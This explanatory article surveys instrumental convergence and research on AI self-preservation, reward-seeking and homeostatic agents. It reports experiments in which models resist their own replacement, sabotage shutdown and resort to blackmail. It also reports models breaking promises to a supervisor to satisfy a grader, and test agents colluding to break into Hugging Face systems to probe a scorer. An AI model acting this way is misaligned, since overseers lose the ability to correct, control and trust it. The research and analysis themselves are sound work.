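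If one option offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose it. If the option extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is virtually certain to choose it. The agent will also accept some loss or risk to get it, if the risk is small enough.

Tarsney argues that, with some idealization, the theorem covers survival, because an agent that survives can either do nothing, which leaves every outcome as likely as if the agent no longer existed, or do something else. This may not be true of a machine that people can replace. If its owners would respond to a shutdown by building a better machine, the old one cannot get the same result by staying on and doing nothing, so the theorem no longer applies.

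Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it may be unclear which option gives an agent more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent choose one outcome to rule out, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it choose one outcome and raise its probability to one half, leaving the other three at one sixth each. The table gives each option's expected utility for two agents, counting a good outcome as 1 and a bad one as 0.

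| Agent's preferences | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are good and one is bad | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is good and three are bad | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to avoid a bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants the power to bring about a good one. Tarsney uses this kind of example to prove that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. Predicting which option an agent would prefer requires knowing something about its goals.

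An agent's behaviour is easier to predict if it has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal would favour seeking such power, unless the agent's prospects were already very good or the attempt would require giving up a great deal. In a world where many agents keep each other in check, as people and countries do now, Tarsney expects the thesis to have relatively little predictive value. The thesis is therefore most informative about the machines that worry people most, but it doesn't show how likely anyone is to build them.

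An agent can gain power in Tarsney's sense without taking it from others. If friends ordering a pizza would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other, so a preference for power leads to conflict with people only in some circumstances.

### Serving a goal and keeping it

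In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal. Sharadin considers accounts based on probability and on how well an action fits a goal, and argues that neither supports the dangerous form of instrumental convergence.

Whether an action promotes a goal can depend on what the action is compared with. Suppose a machine has an 80% chance of finishing its task if it does nothing, 85% if it buys another computer and 95% if it asks a person for help. Buying the computer promotes the goal compared with doing nothing, but a machine that chooses the option most likely to succeed will ask for help. Models based on expected utility avoid the need to pick a comparison because they rank all the options against each other. But that makes the thesis harder to establish,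 since showing that seeking power is useful is no longer enough, and it must be part of the best available plan.

Another dispute concerns the drive to preserve goals, which Omohundro illustrated with the chess robot that resists being made to value checkers. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has, but not to keep those goals. If the robot drops its chess goal at noon, it isn't irrational for it to stop playing at one o'clock, because it no longer has that goal.

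But a robot that still cares about chess at eleven may be able to predict the effects of the change. Suppose it would win 90 more games if it kept its goal and none if it didn't. If it judges future results by the goal it has at eleven, it will try to prevent the change. A commenter on *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* at the forum LessWrong thinks developers will probably build machines with such preferences. The commenter argues that people are roughly like this, that current AI systems seem to be a bit like it, and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't.

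These two positions are compatible. An agent might have no rational duty to protect its goals and still do so because of how it evaluates the future. Whether it does so then depends partly on its design, so goal preservation looks less inevitable than Omohundro suggested.

### The version that survives

The defensible version of instrumental convergence is a conditional claim about incentives. If an agent chooses plans by their expected results, and staying on or gaining power would let it achieve more of what it currently wants, then it has a reason to do so, even if nobody gave it that aim. This condition would hold for many possible goals in many situations, but we can't infer from this how likely a given machine is to meet it.

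Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, describes this kind of dependence with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, in which something is necessary only for a given end. Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals as normal features of advanced AI, because technical fixes will not eliminate them. This seems too strong, since a shorter task or a good replacement removed the machine's reason to disable its switch in the shutdown calculation.

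Having a reason to do something also leaves open whether the agent will do it. A simple way to write the comparison is:

net benefit = gain for the goal − cost of the action − weight given to its other effects

Instrumental convergence implies that the gain from seeking power is often above zero, but an agent seeks power only if the net benefit is positive and no other plan is better. In the shutdown calculation, disabling the switch raised the machine's chance of success by a net 15 percentage points. If the machine also counted defying its operators as a 20-point loss, it would leave the switch alone, despite still having an incentive to disable it.

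To predict what a machine will do, we therefore need to know what it values besides its task, how much power would help, what drawbacks seeking power would have, and which other plans are available. We also need evidence that the machine compares plans in this way. Researchers can measure how thirst or salt appetite strengthens as the need grows, but the theorems provide no such measure for an instrumental drive, whose strength depends on the particular machine and its situation.

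## Self-preservation and resource-seeking in present AI systems

A theorem about possible goals isn't enough to predict what a particular machine will do, so researchers put existing systems in situations where staying on or taking resources would be useful, and record what happens. Most of these tests use *language models*, programs that learn to predict text by training on a very large collection of human writing. Developers then train the models further to carry out requests, often by reinforcement learning, in which a *grader*, usually another program, scores each attempt. In these tests, an *agent* is a language model that can also take actions, such as running commands or sending email.

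If a model acts to prevent its own replacement, there are at least four possible explanations:

- It may have worked out that it can't finish its task once someone replaces it, which would be an instrumental drive.
- It may be imitating how people, or machines in fiction, behave when something threatens them.
- Its instructions may conflict, and it may have misjudged which one comes first.
- Training may have rewarded a broader habit, such as getting past whatever blocks a task, that also works against shutdown.

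More than one of these explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions. For example, clearer instructions should remove confusion but have less effect on a model that values survival for its own sake.

### Judging its own replacement

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) looks for inconsistencies in models' decisions rather than asking models whether they want to survive, because training can teach them to answer no. In each of 1,000 generated scenarios, a company compares the AI system it uses with a possible replacement. The scenario gives both systems' scores on three to five standard tests, and the replacement is always better on average, by up to 5 percentage points. The model judges every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the replacement, with the same scores both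 times.

Migliarini and colleagues count a case as self-preservation only if the model recommends the old system when it is the old system, and the new one when it is the new one. Recommending the old system is not enough to show bias, because a small improvement may not be worth the trouble of switching. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the recommendation reverses in this way. It would be 0% for a consistent model and 25% for one that chose at random.

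| Model | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast (without reasoning) | 77.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 61.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | 20.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |

Of the 23 models in the study, 13 had rates above 40%. General ability did not predict these rates well, since GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are closely related and both did well on a hard science test. All of these models are older than the best ones now available.

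Reversals were most common when the replacement was only slightly better. In one example, the model wrote in its reasoning that the new system scored higher on all four tests. It then wrote a plan to cite stability and integration costs, which nobody had brought up, as reasons to keep the old one.

More reasoning before the answer usually reduced the bias. The rate for gpt-oss-20b was 69.8% with low reasoning and 37.9% with high reasoning. The wording of the prompt also affected the bias. The next table shows the effect of adding a statement to the prompts of two versions of Qwen3-30B.

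| Added statement | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The other system is a competitor | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new system is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| Put the company's interests before your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The reasoning version's rate varied by about 15 points between runs, so its smaller differences may be noise. The effect of describing the new system as a version of the old one is consistent with Bostrom's expectation that software agents will care more about keeping their goals than about keeping a particular body. A model that reasoned this way would object less to a successor that shared its goals. But people also tend to prefer a successor from their own family or firm, so a model could have picked up the same preference from human writing.

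As a control, Migliarini and colleagues asked models to compare the two systems as an outside judge. Most models switched to the better system sooner as the judge than as the system in use. Their decisions as the judge agreed more often with those they made as the candidate replacement than with those they made as the system in use. Ordinary caution therefore does not fully explain their reluctance to switch when they were the system in use.

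This control doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the models were acting as spokespeople. A model may treat "you are the system in use" as a cue to argue for that system, whereas the outside judge had neither a self to protect nor a side to argue for. A better control would ask a model to speak for another company's product. If the reversals were as common there, they would have little to do with survival. Migliarini and colleagues accept that the rate measures the models' choices and not their motives.

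A low rate can be misleading too. A more realistic version used the models' real names and published test results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any other model, including some with lower scores, so its low rate may come partly from a habit of deferring to others. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its own successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude had the stronger results, which looks like loyalty to a product family.

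### Confused instructions or reasoning from a goal

Models only give advice in the two-role test, but in 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research tested agents that could act. The agents worked through a series of math problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models, most notably OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown so that they could continue. A few did so even after being told to allow the shutdown.

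In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind researchers tried to find out why. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version of the test | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown comes before every other instruction | 100% |
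| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No advance mention, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The first figure overstates how much Gemini resisted shutdown, because the researchers counted any action other than immediately asking for the next problem as a failure, and Gemini often tried only to submit its answers early or save its work. The perfect scores are more informative, since no failures in 1,000 runs means the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs when the instructions were clear or the shutdown came after the task.

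Gemini's written reasoning is consistent with this explanation. In the version with advance warning, every time it failed to comply, it had written that it needed to complete its main task or at least avoid losing its progress. In 89% of these failures, it also wrote that the shutdown might be part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind concludes that the models were unsure which instruction took priority, and that the test provides little evidence of a wish to survive.

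Palisade also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance, but some models still resisted. The Google DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording in its own test and found that it worked less well than the team's wording. Chin (2026) reports in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that Palisade saw more resistance when models learned they would never run again. This could reflect some preference for survival, but Gemini complied every time under a similar threat once its instructions were clear. Chin attributes the resistance to pursuing a goal, and notes that none of the groups that ran such tests claims that models have a stake in their own existence.

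These results count against survival as a final goal, but they are expected if the drive is instrumental. In the shutdown calculation, a machine no longer has a reason to disable the switch once its task is finished or if its goal includes accepting shutdown. Gemini complied in both cases, when the shutdown came after the task and when its instructions gave shutdown priority.

A reader of the Google DeepMind post argued that the models had followed the logic of instrumental convergence but gave priority to explicit instructions. On this view, developers could fix each harmful shortcut with another instruction, but they would never think of every shortcut. One of the post's authors disagreed, distinguishing the narrow thought that a shutdown "will stop me from doing that specific task" from a general tendency toward self-preservation that training might produce. He saw evidence only for the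 narrow thought. But Omohundro's argument requires only that thought, provided it recurs across tasks.

Confusion and reasoning from a goal can also work together, because a model that is unsure what its user wants most may still reason well about how to finish the math. An experiment could separate them by leaving the instructions unclear and telling the model that an identical copy will complete its task. A model reasoning from its goal should then resist less, while one that was merely confused about the instructions would have no reason to change.

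### Imitating human writing

Some of the AI behavior that looks most like an animal's struggle to survive comes from a simulation. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) adapted Sugarscape, a computer model from the 1990s in which simple agents compete for food. They gave each language-model agent a store of energy and placed it on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and reaching an energy source supplied 50. An agent that ran out died. Agents could also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbor and take its energy. The prompt included the rules but no goal.

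The agents looked for energy anyway and reproduced when it was abundant. Once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stayed where they were, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

Masumori and Ikegami tested what agents do when they are about to die by placing two of them side by side with 20 units of energy each and none to collect. They then repeated the test with the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" added to the prompt.

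| Model | Trials with an attack, original prompt | Trials with an attack, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Five other models | 0% | 0% |

The five peaceful models included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, so greater capability alone does not explain the attacks. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in most trials.

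Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a real survival instinct, since the model attacked less when it was told of a game. But every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which implies only six trials per condition, so GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 8% of the time. The sentence about the game may also have changed what kind of story the model was continuing. Whatever their cause, the attacks depended on how the prompt described the situation as well as on how much energy the agents had.

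In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe. When the route crossed poison and the prompt warned that stepping on it would soon kill the agent, GPT-4o complied in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every trial. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as self-preservation overriding the task, but an agent that expects to die before reaching the treasure also has a task-related reason to avoid the poison.

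They attribute all of this to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival that models learn along with everything else. This is plausible, but the simulation doesn't test it. A direct test would be to change a model's training text and check whether its behavior changes.

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a study of *agentic misalignment* in which models from several developers, including its own Claude models, handled email for fictional companies. When the emails showed that someone planned to replace the model and also contained embarrassing information about that person, the model sometimes resorted to blackmail. The researchers had deliberately left few harmless alternatives, and they had not seen such behavior in real use.

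In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for what Claude had done. Its safety training might have accidentally rewarded the wrong behavior, the rest of its training might have had a harmful side effect, or the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, might not have prepared it to work as an agent. In the third case, Claude might have treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction often does.

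They found several kinds of evidence for the third explanation. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced misbehavior, even though the stories were not about blackmail. A larger collection, which also included documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Later reinforcement learning did not undo the improvement, as it might have if rewards were causing the problem.

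This is good evidence that text about AI can change how a model behaves under threat, but weaker evidence that science fiction caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without removing the original cause. A model may also imitate and reason from a goal at the same time, for example by imitating a character who works out that blackmail would prevent a shutdown.

Kutasov and colleagues also compared ways of correcting the behavior. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the model declined to misbehave in similar scenarios only reduced misbehavior from 22% to 15%. When the examples included the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people facing dilemmas, worked about as well. This training probably led Claude to weigh the harm of blackmail more heavily against what it would gain, since it is hard to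 see how advising other people would remove an incentive to avoid shutdown.

According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has achieved a perfect score of zero on Anthropic's agentic misalignment test. A perfect score on a known test does not guarantee good behavior elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on scenarios like those in the test, still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

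### Siding with the grader

A model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever earns a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards, and measure it by changing that belief.

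The researchers wrote false news articles, textbook passages and other documents about what the grader and OpenAI's leadership each preferred. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty. A second copy trained on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave both copies the same test and compared them:

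grader gap = rate when the grader rewards the behavior − rate when the grader rewards the opposite

A model that follows its developers would have a negative gap, because the developers always want the opposite of what the grader rewards. A model that ignores both the developers and the grader would have a gap near zero.

They applied this method to versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it could not complete its task without that tool.

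| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the change in its behavior came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. Across 14 coding tests, the gap also tended to grow during training. Gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and the law, changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more obedient in general.

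Højmark and colleagues checked the method on a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), also cites two *system cards*, in which developers report tests of their models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Its card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and that this could affect its behavior.

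The effect may not occur in every model. vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, December 2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too different to produce it, or the o3 result may be less general than it seemed.

Reward-seeking differs from self-preservation. A model that wants a grader's approval for its own sake should accept shutdown if it thinks the grader rewards that, and resist it if it thinks the grader counts only finished tasks. But a model could also seek approval as a means to another goal, such as stopping its developers from changing its goals. Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish these two motives, because the model follows the grader in both cases.

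Training may also explain Palisade's results. According to Chin, Palisade suspects that reinforcement learning on math and coding problems rewards models for getting around obstacles, and a shutdown in the middle of a task is one.

### Why a tendency spreads in training

Whether such a habit spreads depends on how often it occurs as well as how much it helps. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, borrows a method from population genetics to predict this. For a common form of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and learns from the better ones, the basic rule is:

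change in log weight = k × p × A

Here p is the share of attempts that show the behavior, A is how much better than average those attempts score, and k is a constant that depends on the training method. The log weight determines how likely the behavior is in future attempts.

Suppose attempts with the behavior earn g more than attempts without it. The average attempt then earns p × g more than one without the behavior. Attempts with the behavior are above average by (1 − p) × g, and the rest are below average by p × g. Applying the rule to both groups and subtracting gives the growth in the log odds of the behavior:

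growth = 2k × g × p × (1 − p)

If two behaviors have the same advantage, one that appears in half of all attempts grows about 25 times as fast as one that appears in 1%. A useful but very rare behavior may therefore barely spread before training ends, and one that never appears can't spread at all. A related equation for the reward, with k fitted to a single training run, predicted the gains in 318 runs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79.

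Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, addresses the same question for traits in general. Its framework, *trait selection decomposition*, breaks changes in a trait's frequency into the separate training pressures that cause them. The aim is to replace verbal arguments about what training favors with measurements.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task equally. A trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced by only 1% of the training, whereas working out what the grader wants and doing it can be reinforced by all of it. In the paper's toy mathematical model, reward-seeking can prevail even if it is very unlikely at the start, provided that the training is varied enough.

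If this is right, training is unlikely to reward self-preservation directly unless models often face shutdowns they can avoid. It would more easily reward broad habits that happen to have the same effect, such as persistence or attention to the grader. The experiments measured behaviors other than self-preservation, so this is still a prediction.

### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Unlike the scenarios above, this situation was not designed to see whether agents would misbehave. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives an account of the agents' motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based mainly on about 1,300 records of what agents did and wrote while reasoning.

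About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible by accident and still tried to get a passing score. They could already produce the right answers, but wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained in an unintended way. According to METR, they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

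This behavior looks like resource-seeking in service of a goal. The agents sought information and access to other computers because they expected these to help them pass, and their interest in Hugging Face fell when the attack produced little that helped. Their interest in the scorer is also consistent with training having made the models attentive to graders, but METR did not investigate how the behavior arose in training.

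The agents' treatment of their own tasks is harder to explain as self-preservation. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, to get information for the others. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that several volunteers ended their own runs early as a result. Agents also helped others when it did nothing for their own task. When they joined the attack, they recognized that it was unethical and outside their assignment, but explained that the research was useful and that they were generally inclined to help their peers.

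The agents that volunteered may have sacrificed less than it seems. The agents recruiting them looked for volunteers that had nearly used up the resources for their task and so had little to lose by taking a risk. One recruiter argued that an agent had no score left to lose because the scorer would disqualify it anyway. Even so, an agent that valued its own continued operation above all should have refused.

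Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* uses the term *peer-preservation* for models that protect other models from shutdown, often without any obvious incentive. The agents in the Hugging Face attack instead helped one another cheat and sometimes pressed one another into taking risks. They may have learned this teamwork from human writing, or training may have rewarded it. Their written reasons can't establish which explanation is correct, because a model's stated reasoning does not always match the causes of its actions.

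### Whether a model has anything like a need state

Thirst changes an animal's behavior without the animal learning anything new. The closest equivalent in a language model would be a change in behavior while its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. The experiments by Højmark and colleagues and by Kutasov and colleagues do not qualify, because both teams trained their models further.

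A model with fixed weights can still behave differently depending on the text it receives and on its *activations*, the temporary internal numbers it computes from that text. In the Sugarscape-style simulation, the prompt included each agent's current energy at every step. GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down after collecting plenty, somewhat like animals that had eaten enough. But the energy was a number in a description. A reader who isn't thirsty can predict that a thirsty character in a story will look for water, and a model could similarly predict how an agent would act at a given energy level without having a drive itself.

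Researchers can also change the activations directly, a technique called *steering*. They find a pattern of activations that goes with an idea, then strengthen or weaken it while the model runs. Migliarini and colleagues did this with the pattern for "this is a test", because they worried that models showed less bias than usual when a prompt looked like a test.

In a 49-billion-parameter version of Llama, strengthening the pattern lowered the self-preservation rate from 56.7% to 39.9%, while weakening it made almost no difference. In the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B, both strengthening and weakening the pattern lowered the rate, but that model's results varied so much between runs that the change may be due to chance. At least in the Llama model, then, a temporary internal condition changed how often the model favored itself, without any learning.

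The method resembles experiments in which researchers made well-fed mice eat by switching on their AgRP neurons. But those neurons are normally active when food is short, whereas the pattern in the Llama model accompanies a belief about the situation. The pattern can appear without any quantity running low, and nothing the model obtains would satisfy it.

None of these tests of self-preservation checked for a pattern that works like a need state. Such a pattern would grow stronger as some quantity fell, make the model favor whatever restored that quantity, and fade once the model obtained it. It would also have to do this when the prompt did not mention the shortage, since otherwise the model might only be responding to a description of a need.

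## Artificial agents built with set points

Researchers who build a need into an agent know which quantity runs down, what its set point is and what restores it, so they don't have to search for a need state. The agent's body may be only a few numbers in a program, but its motivation can rise and fall with those numbers, as a bodily drive does with the state of the body.

### The parts of an artificial need

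*Interoception* is the sensing of the body's internal state, such as hunger or a racing heart. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, reviews ways to give machines an equivalent. The basic design has four parts:

- internal variables, such as battery charge, temperature or the strain on a motor, which change with the agent's actions and surroundings
- a preferred range for each variable
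- a cost that grows as a variable moves out of its range
- a *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, that takes the internal variables into account

The agent's reward at each step is then:

reward = task reward − λ × cost of leaving the preferred ranges

The number λ (lambda) sets how much the agent's internal state matters compared with its task. Suppose a robot's battery should stay above 30%, the penalty is 1 for each percentage point below that, and λ is 0.5. At a charge of 20%, the robot loses 5 points per step. If only the current step counts, a task that earns 8 points is worth continuing, but one that earns 3 points is not.

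Candia-Rivera suggests that this kind of reward may prevent success at a task from making up for severe internal instability. As the example shows, this works only if the penalty for instability can exceed any reward from the task.

A need can also change how much the agent experiments. In a common type of policy, a number called the temperature controls how often the agent picks an action other than the one it rates highest. If it rates one action at 2 and another at 1, it picks the higher-rated one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. A designer could lower the temperature when the battery runs low, so that the robot goes to the charger it knows, or raise it, so that the robot looks for a new one. Candia-Rivera cites biological parallels for both.

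In this framework, a battery reading counts as interoception only if it helps determine what the machine does, so one that only lights a warning lamp would not count. Candia-Rivera also expects the machine to keep its variables in range when something disturbs them, to adjust its learning or exploration to its own uncertainty, and to change its subgoals when its internal state deviates. None of this requires the machine to feel anything, and Candia-Rivera does not claim that such a machine would.

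### A simulated agent with two needs

In Keramati and Gutkin's original model, the body doesn't change while the agent does nothing, so an agent that reached its set points once could stop acting for good. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) made the internal levels run down constantly. They also made time continuous instead of dividing it into fixed steps, and showed that seeking reward still amounts to keeping the drive low.

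The agent has access to how far each level is from its set point, but it starts with no information about how its body or surroundings work. It trains two neural networks as it acts. One predicts how an action will change the agent's body and position. The other estimates the total drive from the agent's present state onward, with later drive counting for less. For each possible action, the agent adds the drive predicted immediately afterward to the predicted change in the long-run total, then picks the action with the lowest sum. Sometimes it acts at random to explore.

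In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) simulated such an agent. They placed it in a closed square with two resources at fixed points that it had to discover. The set points were 1 for the first resource and 2 for the second, and the agent started with very little of either. It could walk, run, go to a resource, consume it, rest or sleep. Moving without a break built up muscle fatigue, which prevented the agent first from running and then from walking. Staying awake too long left sleep as its only option. Fatigue limited the agent's actions but was not one of the needs in the drive function.

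At first the agent wandered, and its levels of both resources fell to zero and below while its fatigue rose. Then it began to find the resources. After about 3,000 iterations neither level fell below 1 again, and by 8,000 the agent was keeping the first resource near its set point and bringing the second closer to its own. The researchers also looked at runs of 6,000, 10,000 and 14,000 iterations. In the longest run, the agent came to walk directly to a resource when it ran short, and it followed nearly the same path between the two each time. Over its life, about 70% of its actions came from what it had learned and 30% were exploration.

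The simulation shows that an agent can learn to meet two recurring needs without knowing at first where to find what it needs. The test was more forgiving than a real animal's situation, because the agent could recover from any shortage, even a water level below zero, which no animal could survive. Laurencon and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and left out standard techniques that would have made the learning more efficient. The 2021 paper adds that learning could become difficult if the agent had many internal variables.

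The earlier version also mapped how much future drive the agent expected at each place. When the agent lacked a resource, it expected less drive near that resource. The agent's present needs are an input to the estimate, so the value of a place can change with those needs without new learning. But unlike the rats that ran to the salt lever, this agent had been short of its resources many times during training.

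### Linking one agent's needs to another's

A designer can also make one agent's drive depend on another's state. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested whether this leads to helping. They took the idea from experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh.

In the simplest simulation, one agent had food and its partner had none. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and high energy had a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step. The agent with food could eat, which restored its own energy, or pass food to its partner. An episode ended after 2,000 steps, or sooner if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps.

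Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent with food, training each one 20 times. In two of them, they defined its drive as:

drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

| Version | Sees the partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No empathy | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passed food often, needed or not |
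| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when its partner was low |

Episodes became long only in the last two versions. The same division appeared in two more realistic simulations, where energy varied continuously and the agents had to carry food to each other. In one, both agents could move around a field, and an agent whose energy fell too far could no longer move. When the agents' drives were linked, the other agent fetched food and revived it.

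Seeing a partner's need had no effect by itself. This finding is more useful than the unsurprising one that an agent helps when its own reward includes that need. Knowing the partner's energy made the help better aimed, but only in an agent that already had a reason to help.

The weight of 0.5 also leaves the agent partly selfish. If both agents are equally hungry, eating lowers its drive twice as much as sharing does, so it will tend to eat first and share afterward. Laurencon and colleagues had suggested a similar design in 2021 for a whole colony, in which each member's welfare depends on a weighted average of everyone's internal states. In both designs, the agent responds to a number that represents someone else's need. Yoshida and Man gave their agents direct access to that number, but a machine caring for people would have to infer it from how they look and behave, and could get it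 wrong.

### Whether several needs fit into one number

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that a designer can express any goal as maximizing a single number, an idea called the *reward hypothesis*. The drive function is consistent with this because it combines the distances from all the set points into one number. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, agree that having many needs does not refute the hypothesis. They also accept that if the importance of each need varies with circumstances, a model can include those circumstances in the agent's state.

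Their objection is about what kind of goal a need is. A body has lethal limits, so they argue that an animal treats a need as a constraint to satisfy and not as a quantity to maximize. They give the example of gathering food while keeping risk within a "survival budget". Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible but will accept a risk of death of at most 1%, and it has these plans:

| Plan | Average food | Risk of death |
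|---|---|---|
| Always use the safe patch | 4 | 0% |
| Always use the risky patch | 10 | 2% |
| Choose a patch by coin flip | 7 | 1% |

The coin flip is the best plan within the limit. Suppose a designer tries to get the same behavior from a single reward by subtracting a fixed penalty for each percentage point of risk. The risky patch is best if the penalty is below 3, and the safe patch is best if it is above 3. At exactly 3, all the plans score 4, so no penalty makes the coin flip the only best plan.

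The example also breaks a condition called *independence*, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option never reverses the preference between them. Bowling and colleagues proved in 2023 that a single reward can represent an agent's preferences only if they meet five conditions, including this one. The animal prefers the safe patch to the risky one because the risky one exceeds its limit. But if it mixes each patch half and half with the safe one, it prefers the mixture that includes the risky patch, because that mixture falls within the limit.

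The mathematics is sound for a limit on average risk, but it is less clear that animals have such limits. An animal that treated death as extremely bad would behave much the same in most situations, and one number can represent that preference. Hamidi and Deacon also cite simulations in which agents with a separate learner for each need did better in changing environments than agents with one combined reward. Those results suggest that learning is easier when needs are kept separate, which could be true even if one number were enough to define the goal.

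With Candia-Rivera's formula, a large enough task reward can outweigh any fixed amount of harm to the robot's body. A strict limit would rule that out, but the agent could still maximize something else within the limit. The animal in the example still wants all the food it can get at a risk of 1%.

### Whether set-point goals are safer

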